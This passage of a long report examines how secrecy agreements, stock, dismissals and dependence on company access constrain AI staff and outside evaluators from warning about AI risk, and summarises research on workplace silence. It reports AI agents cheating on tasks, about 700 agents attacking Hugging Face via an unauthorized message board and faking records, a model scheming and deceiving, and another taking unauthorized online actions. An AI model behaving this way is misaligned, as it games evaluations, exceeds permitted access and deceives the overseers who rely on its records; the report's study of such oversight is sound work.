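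By late 2026, staff could therefore still speak about general risk, but they were much less free to share unpublished facts, whether they stayed or left. It is harder to say how freely they could criticize their own employer. While working at Anthropic, Hubinger said that the company had no plan for superintelligence. But he is a senior researcher, and the company's chief executive shares many of his fears. A junior engineer at another company might not have dared to say the same. Some British DeepMind contracts include a lifetime ban on criticizing Google, so companies don't all treat such opinions alike.

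### Zarkesh's change of mind

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built internal research tools. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that he quit partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

He starts from a belief he once shared, that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good. Someone who believes this has an unselfish reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and so more easily accepts a safety compromise that stops it from falling behind. But that reason disappears if the rivals turn out to be trustworthy. Anthropic's staff therefore have a motive to think badly of OpenAI, and the motive is strongest in people who see themselves as altruists and would hate to learn that their work does harm.

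Zarkesh had doubts before he left, but wrote that he did not appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) adds that he remembers calling the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there. So he had noticed the conformity, but had not seen that distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies.

Leaving freed him from the fear of punishment, but by his account his opinions also changed, so he wasn't only publishing what he already thought. He became more critical of Anthropic and more charitable toward OpenAI. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, similarly told Mills in September that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

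Distance from Anthropic may not be the whole explanation. Over the following three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other AI companies, people in AI safety and journalists, who have their own biases. A person who gives up a good job also has a motive to conclude that leaving was right, and Zarkesh did become more certain that it was.

Part of Zarkesh's case doesn't depend on his state of mind. Anthropic once promised to pause development on its own under certain conditions, and it removed that commitment. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) dates the change to February 2026 and reports that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. Zarkesh also credits the company with recent sacrifices. It brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved many researchers from making models more capable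 to making them safer. Those decisions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic will never accept falling behind, although it made them at a time of intense public pressure.

### Dismissals with two explanations

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling highly capable AI, for leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo that called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". He said the company told him it had fired him, rather than just warning him, because of the memo. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns.

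The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, the month before. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, partly because she doubted that the company could keep it away from children. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the personnel file. Even if OpenAI dismissed her for her objections, they concerned sexual content rather than catastrophic risk.

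Around October 2, 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers. It said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. The first reports did not include the researchers' own accounts. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had explained too little. He wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step, though he did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets.

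Achiam's question matters because "mishandling sensitive information" could describe both an employee who copied a model for a competitor and one who showed an accident report to a regulator. The 2024 letter had asked companies to protect the second kind of employee once internal channels failed. Robinson's resignation became public a day later, but TechCrunch, as cited by Bot Mutiny, reported no connection.

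A single case may not show whether a company is enforcing a secrecy rule in good faith or using it as a pretext. A researcher with access to the company's records could compare how it treats leaks that make it look bad with how it treats leaks that make it look good. If it fires people for passing on a worrying test result but ignores early boasts about a new model, secrecy probably isn't the real reason for the firings.

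### Losing access without leaving

Some staff lose access while keeping their jobs. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to its team working on how to control highly capable AI. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. A safety researcher without enough computing power still has a salary and vesting shares, but can't run the experiment that would show whether a worry is justified.

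Staff can also lose access through a reorganization. Google moved its responsibility team out of DeepMind, the laboratory that builds its most capable models. If team members no longer see early test results or attend the meetings where the laboratory decides what to release, they will have less to tell anyone. They also remain employees, so they gain none of the freedom to speak that usually comes with leaving. Such a move may be routine, and staff who answer to someone outside the laboratory might judge its work more independently. To assess the effect, outsiders would need to know which documents and meetings the team lost access to, and companies rarely publish that.

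### Whether worried staff should leave

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had endorsed the 2024 letter, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that respected safety researchers make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit staff and reassure politicians even if managers overrule those researchers on everything important. Zarkesh's experience suggests another, that people who stay to do good may struggle to notice when they are no longer doing any.

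The best argument for staying is that people who leave lose their influence and, within months, much of their current knowledge. Nobody outside Anthropic could have moved its researchers to safety work or delayed its training run. If the most worried staff leave, managers will also hear less dissent, as the school officials did in Hirschman's example. If 40 people in a team of 100 think a launch is too dangerous, and half of them resign and aren't replaced, the share of the team who think so falls from 40% to 25%.

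The reaction to Coxon suggests that people who stay can also make a warning more convincing. His first post had 169 million views within days, by paddo's count, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation from OpenAI and 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Sharma wrote about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not say why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety, according to CNN (2026).

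According to paddo, Coxon reached so many more people because colleagues still at the company confirmed what he said. That probably helped, but it can't be the only reason. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before he posted, and the hacking incidents had already alarmed people that summer. The number of views also doesn't measure how many people he persuaded.

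This defense of staying works only if the people who stay speak up, in public or at least to managers. Some accept limits on what they say from the beginning. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he left a grant-making organization to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model. He spoke only for himself, but noted that he had first shown the text to the communications staff of both organizations. He may have done so as a courtesy, but it still gave them a chance to suggest changes.

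Benton looked for a way to leave Anthropic and still have access to the technology. He planned to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems, because he doubted that the political will to restrain AI would emerge "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". He would no longer answer to Anthropic's management, but METR still needs the companies' permission to examine much of what he wants the public to know about.

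## Outside testers who depend on AI companies for access

METR does not need AI companies' money. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of those building the most advanced models, though it uses a lot of free computing from the companies. It depends on them mainly for access, as do other outside evaluators such as the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people. An evaluator that offends a company may not get to examine that company's next model.

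### What testers can't get without permission

Anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results. But a warning is most useful before release, when the company can still change its plans. At that stage, only the company can provide the model. Evaluators also want versions without safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, it may be unable to, or a filter may have blocked the answer. To investigate an accident, evaluators need internal records and staff who can explain them.

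For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). METR (2026) found that the model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. With cheating counted as failure, the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised that task length to more than 270 hours, and METR trusted neither figure. A tester who received only the scores might have published the higher one without noticing the cheating.

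Companies mostly grant this access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) points out. The UK government set up its institute in 2023 without a legal power to demand access to models. The companies' own safety policies commit them to little more. Most of the 12 policies reviewed in Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps. One of Anthropic's policies said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

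### From agreement to report

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the terms an outside evaluator worked under. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate how the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They describe restrictions at every stage.

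| Stage | What the company can limit | What happened in the Hugging Face investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Questions and dates | OpenAI set the dates; the parties agreed on seven questions |
| Access | Models and records | The investigators could not run the main model involved, and had to ask OpenAI for data |
| Testing | Time and computing power | OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice and raised their computing limits |
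| Writing | Confidential details | OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning; the private report had over 100 |
| Publication | Anything not already public | OpenAI could redact it, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work |

Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehavior. That question could have moved some blame away from OpenAI, but it was reasonable. Perhaps 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into by the permitted method, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

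Restrictions on publishing are the hardest for readers to judge. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and their review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone. But METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public facts, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

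This is good evidence that OpenAI did not censor that report. But it doesn't show whether companies have blocked other reports, because the evaluators who wrote them may not be free to say so. The Hugging Face report partly addressed this problem by opening with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the investigators could have changed that statement. The statement works much like the canary statements that some people proposed for former OpenAI staff.

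Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can share with each other. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but a researcher with a worrying result can ask only a few colleagues whether it looks right.

Short deadlines can restrict outside testers as much as secrecy can. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025, and warned that it had used only simple tools. An evaluator in a hurry may miss a dangerous ability, and the company can then truthfully announce that outside testers didn't find one.

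### The contract behind FrontierMath

A contract can prevent an evaluator from disclosing who funds its work. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded it under a contract that barred Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper.

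Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of OpenAI's role only then or later. After a post on LessWrong drew attention to it in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check this.

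Epoch then explained which problems OpenAI owned and could see. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start, and prepared a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. In April 2025 Epoch itself evaluated the public version of o3 and published a score of about 10%, an unflattering result for the company that had paid Epoch to create the test. The lower score doesn't prove that the earlier one was dishonest, since OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems.

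### Closed accounts and the proposed safe harbor

Researchers can test released products without a contract, but they need an account, and companies have closed some researchers' accounts. Most known cases don't concern catastrophic risk. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising on its platform. The company said their browser extension collected people's data without permission, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

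The artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney, an AI image company, banned him after he published images from its system that closely resembled film stills, and banned him again when he opened another account. Midjourney does not seem to have explained the bans publicly. In September 2024, OpenAI emailed warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, saying they could lose access and citing a rule against getting around safeguards. One recipient ran a Mozilla program that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems.

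*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Companies would also let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers or hear appeals. More than 350 people signed a letter supporting the proposal.

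OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published standard wording that AI companies could adopt. No leading AI company seems to have adopted the full proposal. Doing so would make it safer for researchers to test models they can already access, but they would still need an invitation to see an unreleased one.

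### Damaging reports that came out anyway

There seems to be no public case of a leading AI company cutting off METR, Apollo or the UK institute because of a critical report, and all three have produced results unfavorable to the companies. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its report on Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often.

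Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators also reported that about 7% of the agents whose records they saw had successfully faked parts of those records.

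In the same report, the investigators were unusually direct about how dependence affected their work. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next accident, and they wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their motive was largely unselfish, since they were thinking partly of other evaluators and future accidents, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

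The agreed questions probably protected OpenAI more than any softened wording did, because they left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its own investigation was sound. In September 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list all such incidents and to say whether it had restricted the information the investigators received. He also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" (Blumenthal, 2026).

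Anthropic has had critical reviews too. In March 2026 METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the company's supporting claims weak. METR's confidence rested partly on public evidence, since it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

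Another tester, SecureBio, published a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology questions, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio ran that test after a limited release, so OpenAI had less chance to use the result in deciding whether to release the model at all.

On August 4, 2026, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the model's internet access was intentional, so the institute's report exposed a problem with its own test as well as with Anthropic's model. The institute can probably be frank without much risk to its access, because a company that excluded it would come into conflict with the British government.

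That summer Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models. It lifted the pause at the end of August and announced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company blamed poor operational security and flaws in its models, and nothing suggests that it was punishing critics. But evaluators still lost access, and a company that wanted to punish an evaluator could give a similar reason.

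OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access again after the Hugging Face report. This is some evidence against retaliation, although senators were paying attention by then, and excluding METR would have looked very bad.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 METR started to work inside companies for longer periods, and to examine the companies' own systems as well as their models.

| Company | Evaluators | Time | Subject |
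| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, published March 2026 | One from METR | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, agreed by September 2026 | METR | Eight weeks, extendable | Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests |
| OpenAI, published October 2026 | One from METR, one from Redwood | Three weeks | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehavior |

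Both three-week exercises found weaknesses the company hadn't known about, and METR announced this publicly. The companies didn't pay METR for the Hugging Face investigation, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing in six days, which few independent researchers could have afforded.

Evaluators who work inside a company can check some of what it gives them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose which agents' records to hand over, so it could in principle have left out the worst ones. Wijk and colleagues therefore picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the records for the agent that had written each one. If agents missing from the records had written a fifth of the messages, the search would have failed for about 20 of the 100. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. The test isn't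 perfect, because OpenAI had supplied the messages too.

Anthropic's later agreement looks more generous because it gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. But the investigation can continue past eight weeks only if both sides agree, so Anthropic can end METR's access by declining to extend the investigation.

Two policy experts, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the only people known to have examined the Hugging Face attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". According to Common Dreams, they want a federal body that can work with experts such as METR and demand documents and testimony. Investigators with those powers wouldn't need a company's permission for future access.

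### What staff tell reviewers

An evaluator who gains access to a company still relies on its employees to talk. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why employees may hold back. They may fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, or believe that nothing will change. Employees with shares all gain when a model goes on sale, which gives a whole team a reason to stay quiet. If an engineer tells an evaluator that managers knew about a danger and did nothing, the company may also face a stronger claim of negligence later. Some employees don't know whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to talk to an evaluator.

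A company can remove that last doubt by giving explicit permission, as Anthropic did. Homewood and colleagues also recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and whistleblower protections. But anonymity is difficult in a small group. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and a manager who knew their names could probably guess who had made a particular remark.

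Staff sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior managers. Several OpenAI researchers told the Hugging Face investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. The investigators published this in a footnote, even though the wider pattern was outside their agreed questions. But they had asked to speak with the researchers who were investigating the attack, and that group might not have included an engineer whose manager had ignored a warning about the safeguards before the attack.

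## Surveys and statistical studies of silence at work

An engineer who says nothing to an outside reviewer leaves no record of the silence, so economists and accounting researchers have studied it indirectly. They find an event that raises or lowers what people stand to lose by speaking, such as a new law or a grant of shares, and check whether people then say more or less. Most of this research concerns ordinary workplaces, which have enough employees for statistical analysis.

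### Employer reviews after three states narrowed NDAs

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies three state laws that limited what employers could use NDAs to hide. The paper counts nondisparagement clauses as NDAs. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's was the broadest because it covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to agreements that workers had already signed. All three laws protected workers from retaliation, and none stopped companies from protecting trade secrets.

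The three economists measured what workers said through reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate employers from one to five stars. A simple before-and-after comparison would have picked up everything else that changed in those states, including other new laws against harassment. They therefore also compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer, and the three states with the rest of the country. Invented numbers show how this works:

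| Change in average rating after the law | Many NDAs | Few NDAs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three states | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Other states | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The estimated effect is −0.12 − (−0.02) = −0.10 stars. Another law that improved every workplace in California equally would raise both figures in the first row and leave their difference unchanged. A national slump in one industry would affect both rows, so subtracting one row's difference from the other's would remove it.

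In an earlier version of the paper, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) applied this method to about 3.7 million reviews. They estimated that the laws would lower ratings by 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had signed an NDA, compared with one where nobody had. About 60% of workers in a typical industry have signed one, so the average effect was

0.27 × 0.6 = 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48

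That fall in ratings is equivalent to one reviewer in 25 switching from five stars to one. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, the research organization where Sojourner works, puts the fall in the final version at about 6%. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the box for a job's disadvantages and no more in the box for its advantages, which suggests they were adding criticism they had previously left out.

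Reviewers also became less likely to hide their job titles, which Glassdoor lets them leave out. About 16% of those who gave three stars or fewer did so, and the working paper estimated that the laws cut this share by about 23%. That result is less secure than the fall in ratings, because Glassdoor changed its form in December 2018, just before the California law took effect, and fewer people hid their titles afterwards. Sockin and colleagues found that the shift was similar in industries with many and few NDAs, both in states with the new laws and in states without them, so the new form probably doesn't explain their result. The form can't easily explain the lower ratings either, since people who have to reveal more about themselves should rate their employer more kindly.

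The economists could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA and had to rely on averages for 15 broad industries. The results could have been affected if the pandemic hit those industries differently in the three states than elsewhere. In the working paper, controlling for news coverage of NDAs over the previous two years reduced the estimated effect on ratings by a fifth. Some workers may have spoken up because they had read about the issue rather than because their legal position had changed.

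The 6% figure may understate how much NDAs matter for public warnings about AI, because anonymity already gave Glassdoor reviewers some protection that an engineer criticizing an employer on television doesn't have. But the laws covered only speech about unlawful conduct, and a researcher who thinks a future AI model could escape human control usually isn't accusing anyone of breaking the law. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, was still using its restrictive exit agreement five years after the California law took effect.

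### Journalists and safety inspectors

The same laws also make it possible to test whether employees spoke to journalists. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) covered 2,293 public companies from 2018 to 2021 and compared press coverage of those headquartered in the three states with coverage of those based elsewhere. After the laws, the press published 0.243 more articles per company each quarter, or about one more a year, compared with an average of nearly four a quarter.

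The increase came from articles about legal issues, crime and corporate responsibility. The amount of financial news did not change, which fits the researchers' explanation, because the laws freed employees to discuss misconduct but not trade secrets. The number of press releases from companies did not change either.

The evidence that employees were behind the extra articles is weaker. Holstead and colleagues searched the text for references to employees or to anonymous sources, such as "people familiar with the matter". Such articles increased by 0.015 per company each quarter, or about one more article per company every 17 years. Journalists don't always mention that an employee helped them, so the true number is probably higher. But journalists may also have been paying more attention to large California companies for other reasons. The extra non-financial coverage came from companies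 that were already prominent in the news, which fits either explanation. However, the researchers found an increase in each of the three states separately, and it remained when they limited the comparison to neighboring states.

Research on workplace accidents is more relevant to speech about danger. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted more federal safety inspections in states that restricted NDAs than in other states. Reported violations rose too, so the extra complaints probably weren't frivolous. Injuries then fell at the sites that inspectors visited after a tip.

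However, they rose at the same companies' sites in states without such laws, perhaps because managers moved dangerous work there or moved safety staff away. If AI companies responded to stronger speech protections in one country by doing their riskiest work in another, the protections would achieve less than the number of complaints would suggest.

Sockin and colleagues also estimated a 43% increase in safety complaints, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Much of the period after the laws also fell during the pandemic, when workers had many new reasons to complain about safety.

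### Stock options and accounting fraud

Employees who own part of a company lose money if they reveal something that lowers its share price. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect in shareholder lawsuits over false financial reports. They examined 784 lawsuits against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011, according to a summary by the lawyer Cydney Posner (2016).

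Misreporting companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted ordinary staff options on an average of 2.44% of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.37% at those where someone did. The companies that misreported also granted more options during that period than before or after it, and more than similar companies with no known violation. Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to keep quiet.

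In the same issue of the journal, Sloan (2016) objected that the evidence was "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and that further work had to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues accepted that they couldn't observe why anyone spoke or kept silent. A fast-growing company, for example, may hand out many options because it is short of cash and misreport its results because it is under pressure to keep growing. Its staff may stay silent because the fraud is well hidden.

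The sums also look small. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and shares worth $1 billion. Options on 2.44% of the shares would cover $12,200 of stock per employee, and options on 1.37% would cover $6,850. The difference is $5,350 of stock, and the options are worth less than that because employees still have to pay for the shares. Few people would conceal a fraud for that amount, and the company would be paying many employees who knew nothing about it. Managers could have given larger grants to the few who did know, but the averages can't show whether they did.

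The sample is also limited to frauds that came to light. If options kept employees so quiet that nobody discovered a fraud, the company would be missing from the data, and the study would understate the effect.

An experiment can avoid the problem that staff differ between companies, because the researchers assign the options. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 participants how likely they would be to report a fraud. They varied whether the participants' imaginary options would vest soon or much later, and whether the share price was high enough to make the options worth using.

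Among people whose stock options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report fraud than those with worthless ones. If options simply bought silence, people with valuable options about to vest would have been the most reluctant. When vesting was far off, people with worthless options were the most willing to report. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with money at stake may want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. They also found another explanation, that some meant to sell their shares first. Half of the employees in the study who held stock options said they would sell if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading.

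The participants said what they would do in an imaginary case, and people may be less willing to speak up in a real one. But the experiment shows why equity could have different effects at different companies. Someone who can sell their shares before speaking has much less to lose, while staff at a private AI company usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.

Both studies concern fraud, and news of a fraud almost always hurts a company's share price. A warning that a company ignored a failed safety test would probably hurt its share price too, but a warning that AI could kill everyone may not hurt any one company. Owning shares should therefore do more to discourage staff from criticizing their employer than from expressing general alarm. AI researchers' shares can be worth millions of dollars, so their incentive to stay silent may be far stronger than that of the employees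 in Call and colleagues' data.

### The cost of losing a job

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested the effect of fear more directly by studying large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly and so should make workers more willing to risk it. After benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations.

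That last result is the best evidence that fear was involved. If higher benefits had merely coincided with more dangerous workplaces, complaints should have risen at companies with good employee relations too. But the study can't rule out every other influence on complaints, because governments don't raise benefits at random.

Unemployment benefits are typically a few hundred dollars a week, which would make little difference to an AI researcher with $1 million in unvested shares. They might matter more to an untenured biologist who lives on a grant. For the AI researcher, a comparable change would be a contract that let people keep their shares if the company fired them for speaking out.

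Dismissal seems common among people who formally accuse an employer. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, studied up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for allegedly defrauding the US government. According to the lawsuits, companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and retaliated in some way in all but 21%. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people suing a company have reason to describe it as vindictive.

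The researchers also checked public records and compared the whistleblowers with people who had held similar jobs at the same companies. They estimated each person's income from the median for their neighborhood. By this measure, the whistleblowers' annual income was about 7% to 9% lower, even ten years after the lawsuit. Rank-and-file staff bore most of the loss, while middle and senior managers did not seem to suffer much financially. If AI companies are similar, a senior scientist's public candor is not evidence that a junior colleague could safely say the same thing.

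If the employee with $1 million in unvested shares had a one-in-three chance of dismissal instead of one in twenty, the expected loss would rise from $50,000 to about $333,000. But one in three is probably too high for someone who only expresses a general worry, because the people in these lawsuits had accused their employers of specific frauds and were asking courts to punish those employers.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

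Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied fewer people in more detail. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an organization that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

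Between 57% and 67% of these 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range because the sources left some cases unclear. Four received death threats. Half first reported the problem inside their organization, but more than 80% eventually went to someone outside it. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, usually alongside other motives.

This is a reasonable description of what happens to well-known whistleblowers, but it can't explain why other people keep quiet, because everyone in the sample spoke. If 87% of them had moral motives, perhaps 87% of their silent colleagues did too, in which case moral motives don't explain why some spoke and others didn't. Beri and Baker recognized this problem and recorded what they could about colleagues who chose not to report, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

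The retaliation rate could understate or overstate the risk of reporting. Suppose 100 employees know about a safety violation. If they reported it, 80 of them would certainly lose their jobs, while the other 20 have powerful friends and face only a 50% risk. If only those 20 report it, a researcher who studies the whistleblowers will find that the company punished half of them, although the average risk for all 100 employees was 90%. But journalists are drawn to stories about people who suffer for telling the truth, so a list of famous cases may contain too many victims.

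Fame also distorts the figures on anonymity. Only 13% of the sample reported anonymously, but people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Beri and Baker warn against applying that figure to whistleblowers in general.

### Asking the people who kept quiet

One way to study silence is to ask people who may have kept silent. For "Security Measures and Freedom of Thought" (*Yale Law Journal*, 1952), the psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed federal employees in Washington about the government's loyalty and security programs. Under these programs, people could lose their jobs over their political associations.

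The employees described unwritten rules for staying out of trouble. Some thought it unwise to discuss whether communist China should join the United Nations, or to bring certain magazines to the office. No regulation required this, but people guessed what might look suspicious and avoided anything close to it. Jahoda and Cook talked to a small group, had no interviews from before the programs began and called their work exploratory, so their study can't show how common such caution was or how much of it the programs caused. But these employees were in a situation closer to that of nuclear scientists with clearances than the people in any of the company studies were, because they depended on the government's trust and feared losing it over their opinions.

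Nobody seems to have published a survey asking a representative sample of AI company staff whether they have held back a concern about catastrophic risk. Like petitions, an ordinary questionnaire would miss frightened staff if they suspected that their employer could identify them.

Survey researchers have a way around this, called randomized response. Each person privately flips a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, they answer honestly. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether it came from the coin or from the person. If π is the share of staff who have held back a concern, the expected share of "yes" answers is

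0.5 + 0.5π

If 65% of staff answer "yes", then π is about 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30%. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the method is practical for a whole company but not for a safety team of ten. It also depends on staff trusting that the coin toss hides their answers, and it misses people who have talked themselves out of worrying.

### Whether warnings from AI companies are marketing

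Money could also lead people at AI companies to say too much. Some critics think the companies talk about extinction to sell their products, because describing AI as powerful enough to kill everyone suggests that it can also do office work. Others think the companies want to distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to persuade governments to let only a few large companies build AI.

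In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called all these explanations "clearly false". He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

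If the warnings were mainly marketing, people outside the companies should have been much less worried than people inside. The survey makes it hard to believe that the academics, most of whom had no product to sell, were that much less worried. But it doesn't show that the two groups are equally worried, because Alexander cites no survey of company staff to compare it with. He relies on estimates from individuals, and those estimates answer different questions.

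| Who | Connection to AI companies | Estimate | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over half of surveyed researchers | Mostly none | At least 10% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10% to 50% | AI destroys humanity |
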